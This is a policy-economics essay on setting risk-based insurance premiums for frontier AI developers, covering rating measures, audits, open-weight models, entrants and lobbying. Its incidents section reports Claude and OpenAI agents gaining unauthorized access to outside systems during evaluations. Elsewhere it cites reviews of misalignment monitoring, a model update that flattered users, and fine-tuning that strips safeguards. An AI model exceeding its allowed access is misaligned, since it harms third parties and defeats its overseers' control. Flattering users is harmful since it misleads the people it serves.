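A government could avoid the problem by measuring what models can do. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it, with other measurements, to set common limits on progress. Kaplan supports shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer whose premium depended on pretraining loss could shift effort to that later stage.

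Direct tests of capability depend on how hard the tester tries. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power in a test changes its measured capability, and even how fast the frontier seems to move. A developer that tested thoroughly would therefore find more danger in its own model and pay a higher premium. A safety-leading developer at the frontier would do badly on this measure unless the formula also gave credit for safeguards.

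### Audits and incidents

An audit could earn a developer that credit, if the auditor sees enough. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples left out of its public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

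This is a poor basis for a lasting discount. If the risk is low because the model's capability is limited, the premium should rise with the next, stronger model. The review was also light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessments but could publish less. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other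 developers speed up. A government agency could see such evidence in confidence, but a rival paying a higher premium because of it could not check the comparison and would probably sue.

Audits also penalize the companies that allow them if their competitors can refuse. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. No comparable findings exist for developers that did not take part. Audit results would work as a rating factor only if the government made audits compulsory or treated a refusal as a bad result.

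The incident record has the same weakness, and both of the top-ranked American developers had serious incidents in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only in August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

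A developer that had never searched would have reported none of the four incidents. If each reported incident raised the premium, Anthropic would have paid more because it had searched, and so would any company that followed its example. A sensible formula would have to charge more for incidents that outsiders discover than for those a developer reports itself.

It would also have to decide which organization each incident should count against. The same outside partner built all four evaluations and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate case in which government testers connected the model to the internet on purpose. The model went beyond what the test allowed in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. In all these cases the models ran without the cyber safeguards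 that Anthropic adds to its public releases, so the incidents are better evidence of how the models behave than of the risk to an ordinary customer.

Near misses like these matter because catastrophes are too rare to be a useful basis for rating developers. A developer with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing one has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without doing so, and a developer three times as risky has a 97 percent chance. A decade without a catastrophe therefore raises the odds that a developer is the safer of the two by only about 2 percent.

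### Asking experts, including the competitors

The expert survey in Trout's program would avoid most of these measurements. It uses a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards honest answers even when nobody can check them, and it would work as follows:

1. The agency asks how likely specific disasters are.
2. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Most respondents are independent experts, but the developers take part too.
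3. The agency pays more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than respondents predicted.
4. It uses the answers to set the premium scale.

The main part of the payment in step 3 is an information score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share of respondents to its predicted share. Suppose 40 percent of respondents say a disaster is more likely than 1 in 1,000, but the group had predicted that 25 percent would. That answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The opposite answer, which 60 percent gave when the group had predicted 75 percent, scores about −0.22.

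This favors honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is high expects that view to be more common than the group predicts, and so expects the honest answer to score best. This holds only if respondents believe that a large enough majority of the others are answering honestly.

Developers have an incentive to understate the risk because they pay the premium. Trout suggests either making the survey payments large enough to outweigh that incentive or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's premium. Under the second option, developers could all pay less by agreeing to give low estimates. But each would do better by breaking the agreement, because a high estimate raises only its competitors' premiums.

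Trout presents this as a defense against collusion, but it also allows a developer to raise its rivals' costs by overstating their risk. Suppose 50 people respond, the honest estimate for each developer is a 2 in 1,000 chance of a $20 billion loss, and the agency averages the answers. If one developer answers 12 in 1,000 for its rivals, each rival's premium rises by about $4 million, or 10 percent, while its own premium doesn't change. If five developers all do this to each other, each pays about $16 million more.

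Using a median would remove most of this effect, and Trout's large majority of independent experts would dilute it. A developer that exaggerated would also lose some of its survey payment. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers, but a developer exaggerating alone isn't colluding.

A developer can also use the questions in a subtler way to look safer than its rivals. If the questions are about danger at each level of compute, a developer with efficient methods can answer honestly about models of its own size and give alarming answers about the larger models its rivals train. It might sincerely believe the alarming answers. Trout thinks the available studies support the method but wants more tests, and a test in which the respondents compete with each other would be especially useful.

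Friedman relies on rivalry in a different way. Because developers would share the cost of one another's disasters, each would have a reason to monitor the others and press them to be safer. What they learned could improve a rating, but competitors would have a financial stake in what they reported, since it would affect how the cost was divided.

### Whether anyone has a secure lead

The broadest public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine developers up to June 3, 2026. It used public documents and a company survey, which five developers answered. Seven outside experts graded the developers in six domains covering 37 indicators. Grades range from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and the overall score is the average of the domain scores.

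| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

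Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six domains. OpenAI led in risk assessment, the domain most relevant to an insurer. On this evidence, Anthropic best fits the label "safety-leading", but its lead over OpenAI is much smaller than the gap between the top three and the other developers.

Suppose each developer's premium per unit were proportional to how far its score falls short of 4.3. Anthropic would pay 1.64, OpenAI 2.02, Google DeepMind 2.29 and Meta 2.98. In the Cournot model, Anthropic would be worse off than with no premium if it competed only with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but slightly better off if Meta were in the market too. So its interest in a risk-based premium would depend on whether the weaker developers had to pay.

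The institute did not design the Index to price anything. A score of 2 doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 4, and the panel had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. Some indicators, such as user privacy, have little to do with catastrophe. The institute could not verify what companies said about themselves, and it stopped collecting evidence before most of the 2026 incidents became known.

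The Index grades developers' practices, but expected loss also depends on what their models can do. According to the institute's report, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. A developer with mediocre safeguards and a weak model could easily have a lower risk rate than the top-ranked developer with a model like Mythos.

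The Index gives credit for a company's engagement on AI safety regulation, so a developer could improve its score by lobbying for safety rules. This indicator would cause trouble in any government premium formula, because a developer would earn a discount by supporting the scheme.

Rankings also change quickly. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The top three kept their places, but they might not over the life of a premium law, which would outlast many models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. If so, Anthropic could owe a large backstop premium even if it owed less than its rivals.

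A developer can benefit from lobbying for risk-based premiums even if it might lose its safety lead. In the three-firm Cournot example, switching from flat to risk-based premiums raised the safest developer's profit by 100 and lowered the riskiest one's by 92. If today's safest developer had a 30 percent chance of becoming the riskiest, its expected gain would still be about 42. The gain disappears only when that chance passes 52 percent. This calculation assumes that the rating reflects real risk. A developer that also worries the agency will choose the wrong measures may prefer a predictable flat premium.

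### Doing more than the rules require

A developer that expected a good rating would still have to persuade the government that strict standards are affordable. Regulators usually know less than companies about the cost of compliance, and they won't simply believe a company that says the cost is low, because they know the company may gain from a strict rule. In *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (2008), the economist Vincenzo Denicolò models a company that signals its low costs by voluntarily exceeding the current rules. The regulator concludes that strict rules are cheap to meet and adopts them, which costs the company's rivals more than it costs the company.

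In an invented example, a safety standard costs a developer 20 if the technology is cheap and 90 if it is expensive. A law imposing the standard on everyone would be worth 50 to the developer. The developer would meet the standard voluntarily at a cost of 20 but not 90, so a regulator that sees it comply can infer that the cost is low. If compliance cost 20 in both cases, the developer would comply either way, and the regulator could not infer from this whether the technology was cheap.

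Most published safety frameworks are weak evidence that a developer is safer, because writing one costs a careless company about as much as a careful one, and the company can revise it later. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had made the pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. A regulator who had taken those pledges as proof that pausing was cheap would have been misled.

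Much of the cost of pausing alone, however, is the business lost to rivals that carry on. A rule that applied to everyone would remove most of that loss, so the retreat doesn't prove that strict rules would be expensive. A developer could in good faith abandon a promise it had made alone and still want a law imposing the same duty on all its competitors.

Some voluntary steps fit the theory better because they take effort and outsiders can check at least part of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If that goes well, competitors will find it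 harder to call such access impractical, and a government could require it for a lower premium.

Anthropic's stated reason is to give the public and governments better information, and it may have other motives, such as attracting customers and staff. A company may also exceed the rules to persuade the government that no law is necessary, which is the opposite of Denicolò's prediction. The voluntary step looks the same whether a company wants a law or wants to prevent one, but the difference shows in what it asks legislators to do next.

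## Why open-weight developers and late entrants would probably object

Companies that expect a bad rating have as much reason to oppose risk-based premiums as a safety-leading developer has to ask for them. Open-weight developers give up many of the controls that would earn a discount. Late entrants have little revenue to pay a premium, and regulators know little about them. But some designs would leave both groups better off than no backstop would, so neither is certain to object.

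### What open weights do to a rating

A closed developer can withdraw a faulty model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model but could not recall the copies. Hosting sites can take down a dangerous model, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that determined people can still find copies elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix.

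Suppose a model has an expected loss of $10 million in its first year, falling by 30 percent a year as users move to newer models. If a closed developer finds a defect after one year and withdraws the model, the total expected loss is $10 million. For an open-weight model, the losses continue in later years (10 + 7 + 4.9 and so on) and total about $33 million. An agency worried that the developer might go out of business would want the whole $33 million on the day of release.

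Use is also hard to monitor. A closed developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off abusers, but nobody can do this for copies running on other people's machines. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. An agency setting premiums would therefore be unsure of an open-weight developer's exposure as well as its risk rate.

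Users can remove the safeguards too. Some safeguards are filters that run alongside the model, and a user with the weights can leave them off. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which a user can undo by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Casper and colleagues say people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

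According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leaving dangerous material out of the training data can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The results are mixed, however. OpenAI reported that versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm stayed below its high-capability thresholds, but another study found that filtering did not work on gpt-oss.

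A good formula would base each open-weight developer's premium on tests of altered versions of its model. A fixed surcharge for publishing weights would be simpler, but the developer would owe it whether or not it had filtered its training data.

It is unclear who is responsible when somebody alters an open-weight model and causes harm with it. If courts blamed whoever altered the model, a backstop that covered only developers' legal liabilities would rarely pay out for the original developer, which could lower that developer's premium. Trout's premium could still be high because it partly works as a tax on danger. Open-weight developers therefore have a reason to prefer a backstop that covers only legal liability, along with a rule that holds the person who altered the model responsible.

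Finally, much of an open-weight model's use earns its developer nothing. Suppose a closed developer sells 10 units of use at 100 each and owes a premium of 2 per unit, so it pays 20 on revenue of 1,000, or 2 percent. An open-weight model also gets 10 units of use, but its developer sells only one of them, at a price of 30, while other companies and private users run the other nine. If the agency counts all the use, the open-weight developer owes 20 on revenue of 30. Counting only the unit it sells would reduce the premium to 2 but leave out most of the danger.

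### The argument that openness lowers risk

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies and groups signed an open letter in response, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which appeared on Microsoft's website. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that outsiders can examine open models and fix their flaws, that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

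Some evidence supports the argument about outside scrutiny. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. When more people examine a model, they are more likely to find a flaw, but for the reasons above, finding it does not remove it from the copies already in use.

The argument about defense is more doubtful. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that wide access seems at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense such as a vaccination campaign takes years. Software supports the letter's argument better, because defenders can use the same model to find a flaw and patch it. The balance probably differs between types of disaster, so premiums might have to differ too.

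Even if the letter is right, a premium based on each developer's own expected loss would not reflect these benefits. Suppose an open-weight release adds $30 million a year in expected losses through misuse but prevents $40 million in losses from other models, because defenders use it to find weaknesses. Society is $10 million better off, but the developer's premium rises by $30 million and its rivals get the saving. To correct for this, the agency would have to estimate both amounts, and the prevented losses are even harder to measure than the added ones.

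Another approach is to charge only for marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that posed by existing models. This would be cheap for a developer whose model resembles an existing one, but expensive for the first to release something new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up. Ten releases that each raise the total risk by 5 percent would together raise it by about 63 percent.

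An open-weight developer could also pay a lower premium if its models are less capable. In July, British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

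That advantage probably won't last. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on general measures of capability. If hacking skill follows the same pattern, new open models will soon have abilities that justified a high premium for closed ones.

### Who publishes leading open-weight models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. On September 1, closed models held the top four places in a general ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and open-weight models held the next four. The best open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost 30 percent as much. Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those. Mozilla, which compiled these figures, campaigns for open software and signed the July letter, but the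 rankings come from other organizations.

Several American and European companies still publish weights. France's Mistral has built much of its business on open weights. Meta has published its Llama models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025. NVIDIA announced another set of open models in December 2026. In early October, Olson (2026) reported in *Powerful open model is set to shake up AI race* that the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection would soon release a model expected to compete with the best Chinese ones. Three days later, Capelouto (2026) counted several Western open releases within a week in *The West’s open-source AI race kicks into high gear*.

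The House Homeland Security Committee concluded on November 20 that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, and recommended building one. An American open-weight developer could cite that recommendation against any premium that made its models more expensive.

Mistral and Reflection depend on open weights much more than OpenAI, which sells closed models, or Nvidia, which sells the chips that run both open and closed models. Mistral also came last in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, so it would have paid the highest rate under a premium based on those grades.

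### When rivals escape the premium

A US agency would struggle to collect premiums from Chinese developers that offer their weights for download and may have no American assets. This also weakens the safety leader's motive to support risk-based premiums, because it gains from them mainly when they raise its rivals' costs.

In the earlier leader-and-fringe example, the leader pays a premium of g per unit, and the fringe pays f and supplies p − 20 − f at price p. If half of the fringe's supply escapes the premium, the total becomes

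(p − 20 − f)/2 + (p − 20)/2 = p − 20 − f/2.

The premium therefore has only half its former effect on the fringe's supply. The leader's best price is now 45 + f/8 + g/2, and its profit is

2(25 + f/8 − g/2)².

The leader earns 1,250 without any premium. A premium raises its earnings only if f/8 is larger than g/2, so g must be below f/4. When every rival paid, g only had to be below f/2.

| Premium per unit (fringe / leader) | Price | Leader's profit | Profit of the fringe half that always pays | Profit of the other half |
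|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 1,250 | 156 | 156 |
| 8 / 2, all rivals pay | 48 | 1,352 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 / 2, half escape | 47 | 1,250 | 90 | 182 |
| Flat, about 2.95, half escape | 46.84 | about 1,142 | 143 | 180 |

With premiums of 8 and 2, the leader no longer does better than it would with no premium. The half of its rivals that escape the premium do best, since they sell at a higher price and pay nothing. The other half, which pay, lose out to both the leader and the rivals that escape, so an American open-weight developer could reasonably complain that the scheme helped Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks had objected to the idea of a federal AI regulator on similar grounds, saying it would handicap the United States against China because China would not adopt the same constraints.

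The leader would still prefer risk-based premiums to flat ones. The flat premium in the last row raises the same revenue but leaves the leader about 108 worse off, compared with about 192 when every rival paid. Bringing the escaping half into the scheme would be worth 102 to the leader, nearly as much as switching from flat to risk-based premiums. A safety-leading developer might therefore put as much effort into influencing who has to pay as into influencing how the agency rates them.

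Half may be too high or too low, depending on who the leader's customers are. Judging by the OpenRouter figures, Chinese models supply much of what price-conscious software developers use. Olson reports that all open-weight models together account for a small proportion of use among business customers, a far richer market. A leader that sells mainly to banks would lose less of its motive than one that sells to hobbyists.

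The government could charge the American companies that host Chinese models, but this would miss people who run their own copies. Hosts would object that they did not train the models and can see only their own share of the use. The administration has also considered sanctions on Chinese labs that it accuses of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Sanctions would exclude these rivals, which would help the leader more than charging them would. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models during the summer and decided against it.

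Anthropic's position gives mixed evidence about its motives. Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, although it would have removed competitors that a premium cannot reach. He said a ban would not stop criminals, and that protecting American companies from competition had never been his aim. But he also asked for tighter limits on selling chips to China, a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. These measures would burden Chinese rivals, but they also fit the security concerns he has expressed for years.

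### What a late entrant would pay

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), written when the industry was much smaller, explains why entry is hard even without a premium. Training a frontier model costs a lot and running it costs little, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost thinly. A lump-sum premium would add to the fixed costs that a small company must spread over few customers, so a charge that is negligible for Anthropic could take much of a newcomer's revenue.

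The burden on an entrant is heavier if developers owe the premium when they train a model, because the entrant must pay before the model has earned anything. Suppose the revenue arrives two years later, and investors want a 25 percent yearly return from an entrant but 10 percent from an established company. To cover a $100 million premium, the entrant then needs $156 million in revenue and the established company needs $121 million.

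A premium charged per unit of output would be easier on entrants because it starts small and grows with sales. This kind of premium also raises market prices the most, so an entrant and a safety leader might both prefer it to a lump sum.

The agency would also know less about a new company. Insurers often handle this by mixing what they know about a customer with a default for similar customers:

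premium = Z × the developer's own estimated loss + (1 − Z) × the default.

Z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the insurer trusts the individual estimate. Suppose two developers each have an estimated loss of $20 million, but the agency sets Z at 0.6 for the established one and 0.1 for the newcomer. If the default is the industry average of $40 million, the established developer pays $28 million and the newcomer pays $38 million. If the agency makes a pessimistic assumption about unknown companies and sets the default at $60 million, they pay $36 million and $56 million.

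The newcomer could fairly ask what the established company has done to earn the higher Z. As the earlier calculation showed, ten years without a catastrophe hardly distinguishes a safe developer from one three times as risky, so age alone should count for very little. Audits and near misses are more informative, and a newcomer could have an audit in its first year.

A harsh default does keep risky developers from paying too little. If audits are voluntary and the default is the average of $40 million, a developer with an expected loss of $60 million will avoid an audit and pay the default. If the default is $60 million, safer developers will get audited to prove they deserve a lower premium, and only the riskiest will have no reason to. But a start-up that cannot afford an audit will be indistinguishable from a developer that avoided one to hide its risk.

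### Why entrants are a cheaper political target

Salop and colleagues argued in 1984 that companies seeking a cost-raising rule get a "better buy" by burdening potential entrants than by burdening established rivals. In their model, the companies that want a rule may have to outspend the companies it would hurt. An established rival has already paid for its equipment and cannot get the money back, so if a rule drives it out, it loses everything it would have earned above its running costs. A potential entrant has not spent that money yet, so it loses only the profit it would have made after paying for the equipment.

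Suppose a company in the market would earn 10 above its running costs, and entering costs 8. An established rival would spend up to 10 to defeat a rule that excluded it. A potential entrant would spend only 2, because it would still have to pay to enter, and a company not yet founded cannot spend anything. If removing the rival's or the entrant's output is worth 5 to the leader, the leader can afford to outbid the entrant but not the rival.

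Vipra and Korinek warned regulators to watch for leading developers lobbying to deter new ones. Similarly, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and others think scrutiny of open-weight models could entrench the largest companies. This concern is serious for the premium because Congress would design it mostly in consultation with today's developers.

AI entrants, however, have richer allies than the 1984 model allows for. Reflection has Nvidia's backing and has discussed its AI model with people in Washington. Nvidia wants many developers buying its chips, and software companies want cheap models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points to these commercial interests behind the July letter. In the invented example, the entrant would spend only 2, but its suppliers and customers might add 5 or 10.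 They would still have to agree on who pays, since each benefits from lobbying that the others fund.

### What entrants have said about safety rules

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, signed the July letter, as did Mistral, Reflection and the American start-up Arcee AI. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". The second request is hard to reconcile with a catastrophe premium, which charges developers for disasters that have not happened.

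The letter mainly opposed a ban, though, and does not mention insurance. A company might oppose a ban on open weights but accept a price on them. The signatories also were not all entrants. When the letter first appeared with 25 signatures, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the missing companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer, since OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials before releasing a model. A developer can evidently pass up a chance to burden its rivals if it fears that the government will use the same power against it.

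Cohere and Mistral both signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to track, document and report serious incidents. This suggests that entrants don't reject every safety rule. But it is weak evidence of how they would react to being charged a premium, because reporting costs a small company much less than a premium in the tens of millions would.

### What could win their support

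Private insurers offer only limited cover for AI losses, so a backstop could help small developers reassure cautious customers. Banks and the Pentagon already avoid the most capable Chinese models because of security risks. An American or European open-weight developer with federal cover could offer such customers an assurance that a Chinese rival outside the scheme could not. The cover would help most if it included harm from copies that customers had altered.

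A cap on liability would add little protection for a start-up, which can't lose more than its assets. Suppose a company with $200 million in assets has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss. The expected loss is $20 million a year, but the company's own expected cost is only $200,000, because it can lose only its $200 million. Under a full risk-based premium, it would pay $20 million a year to remove that $200,000 cost. Start-ups therefore have little reason to want a backstop at full price, though they might welcome a heavily subsidized one.

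A rich company that publishes weights, such as Meta or Nvidia, might however accept a high premium in return for a cap on claims from copies already downloaded. It has enough money to be worth suing, and it cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Exempting small developers would be the easiest way to win their support. An exempt developer is in the same position as the escaping rivals in the table, whose profit rose from 156 to 182, so it could reasonably campaign for premiums it would never pay. Amodei mentions recent industry proposals to test the most capable models, whatever their origin, while exempting less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

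Each exemption costs the safety leader some of its gain, however. If a share u of the fringe's supply is outside the scheme for any reason, the leader gains over having no premium only when

g < (1 − u)f/2.

With premiums of 8 and 2, the leader gains only if u, the share of the fringe's supply that escapes the premium, stays below one half. If Chinese models already made up 40 percent of that supply, exempting domestic start-ups with another 10 percent would eliminate the rest of the gain. A leader that wanted to burden its rivals would resist wide exemptions, but one that mainly wanted the law to pass, or to pay less than under flat premiums, might offer them.

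### Softer designs and their cost to safety

Thresholds are the simplest way to protect small companies, but the premium gives developers below the threshold no reason to be careful. Also, if a developer owes $40 million as soon as it crosses a compute threshold, it may train a slightly smaller model to avoid the charge. The agency can prevent this by charging only for the compute above the threshold, as income tax brackets do with income.

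Rapid progress makes it hard to set a threshold based on capability. If the agency fixed the threshold at today's frontier, leading open-weight models would reach it in about four months. If the threshold rose with the frontier, developers behind the frontier would remain exempt indefinitely, even if their models became more dangerous than those that first justified a premium.

Provisional ratings are fairer to companies without a record. A new developer could pay the average premium of $40 million for two years and settle the difference after an audit. If its expected loss turned out to be $20 million a year, it would get $40 million back. If the loss were $60 million a year, the developer would owe another $40 million, but a reckless start-up may have no money left by then. The agency could demand a deposit, but that would bring back much of the burden the provisional rating was supposed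 to remove. Paying for the new company's audit would probably be cheaper, and would let the agency keep a harsh default for developers that refused to be audited.

A credit for new firms can preserve their incentive to be safe if it is a fixed amount rather than a percentage discount. Suppose a careful entrant would owe $20 million and a careless one $60 million, so care saves $40 million. A 50 percent discount reduces the bills to $10 million and $30 million, which halves that saving. A fixed credit of $15 million reduces them to $5 million and $45 million, which leaves the full $40 million difference. A fixed credit above $20 million would weaken the incentive unless the government paid the careful entrant the excess in cash.

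Either kind of credit may also let in a developer that could not have covered the cost of its own risk, and someone else would have to make up the missing revenue. If other developers do, a safety leader would again be paying a cross-subsidy. The credit would also need an end date and a rule to stop companies from reorganizing to count as new.

For open-weight developers, the agency could link the premium to staged release. A developer would first offer the model only through its own service, at the rate for closed models, and would owe the higher rate when it published the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release because it lets developers discover unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. A developer that found a serious problem would save money by keeping the weights private. This keeps most of the safety incentive, but it would do little to win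 over companies whose business depends on publishing weights, because it only delays the higher charge.

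## When a private gain turns into lobbying

A developer that would profit from risk-based premiums still has to persuade Congress to adopt them, while rivals that would pay more try to stop the developer. Whether the developer lobbies for the premiums depends on its chances of winning and on what else it could get from Congress for the same money.

### Bidding for a rule

Salop and colleagues treat the contest as an auction. Companies bid with lobbying, lawsuits, economic reports and campaign contributions, or with a credible threat to spend money on them. A legislature might adopt a rule that favors one group of companies under any of three conditions:

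- the favored group gains, whatever happens to the others;
- the favored group gains more than the others lose;
- both groups gain.

The loosest condition applies when the favored group controls the legislature. The middle one applies when the contest is open and each side will spend up to the amount it stands to win or lose. The strictest applies when legislators refuse to hurt any group of producers.

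In the earlier leader-and-fringe example, premiums of 8 for the fringe and 2 for the leader raise the leader's profit by 102 and cut the fringe's by 112.5. A legislature controlled by the leader would adopt them, but in an open contest the fringe could outspend the leader. If the fringe still paid 8 and the leader paid nothing, the leader would gain 208 and the fringe would lose 132, so the leader would win even an open contest. With the fringe's premium at 8, the leader wins that contest only if its own premium is below about 1.75. No pair of per-unit premiums benefits both sides in this market, because the leader gains only if its premium is less than half the fringe's, and the fringe gains only if the leader's premium is more than 1.5 times the fringe's.

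These figures compare the premiums with having none. If Congress has already decided to charge for a backstop, the alternative is a flat premium of about 3.65, which raises the same revenue. Switching from the flat premium to premiums of 8 and 2 raises the leader's profit by about 192 and lowers the fringe's by about 90. The leader could therefore win a lobbying fight over how to divide the charge, even if it would lose one over whether to charge developers at all.

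The leader may also win for less than the maximum bid. Rivals that expect to lose may not fight, and then the leader only has to spend enough to make its threat believable. Salop and colleagues compare two rules that favor one group over another. The harsh rule is worth 100 to the favored group and costs the other 80, while the milder rule is worth 90 and costs 50. If a threat is enough, the favored group will choose the harsh rule. If it has to spend as much as its rivals stand to lose, it will choose the milder one, which leaves it 40 instead of 20.

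### What the auction leaves out

The model assumes that each group acts as a single unit. In practice, every small developer would like the others to pay for the campaign. If this free riding cut the fringe's spending by even a tenth, the leader could outbid it over the 8 and 2 premiums. Free riding is less of a problem for large companies. In the earlier Cournot market with three firms, A gains 100 and C loses 92 when premiums switch from flat to risk-based, and each has enough at stake to hire its own lobbyists.

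The model also leaves out customers. The premiums of 8 and 2 cost them about 220 compared with no premium, which is more than the fringe loses, but Salop and colleagues assume that customers can't organize. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, add that customers may not notice a barrier to competition, because it raises prices only indirectly. Taxpayers understand government spending more easily. A premium that covers the full expected loss therefore has a political advantage over a subsidized one.

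Officials have aims of their own. When the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he expected to teach regulators some economics but found that many already knew it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he concluded that they were trying to minimize their mistakes, their enforcement work and the anger of legislators. Simple rules that apply to everyone reduce mistakes and are easier to enforce. This is a serious obstacle to risk-based premiums, since an agency would have to judge each developer's safety and defend every judgment. It might well settle for a charge on compute, which is easy to administer but ignores safeguards.

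A leader's rating might also get worse. If the agency later decided that the leader was as risky as the fringe, both would pay 8 and the leader's profit would fall to 1,058, which is 192 less than with no premium. The leader therefore gains on average from the premium only if the chance of a downgrade is below about 35 percent. If it also has to spend 50 on lobbying, the limit falls to about 18 percent.

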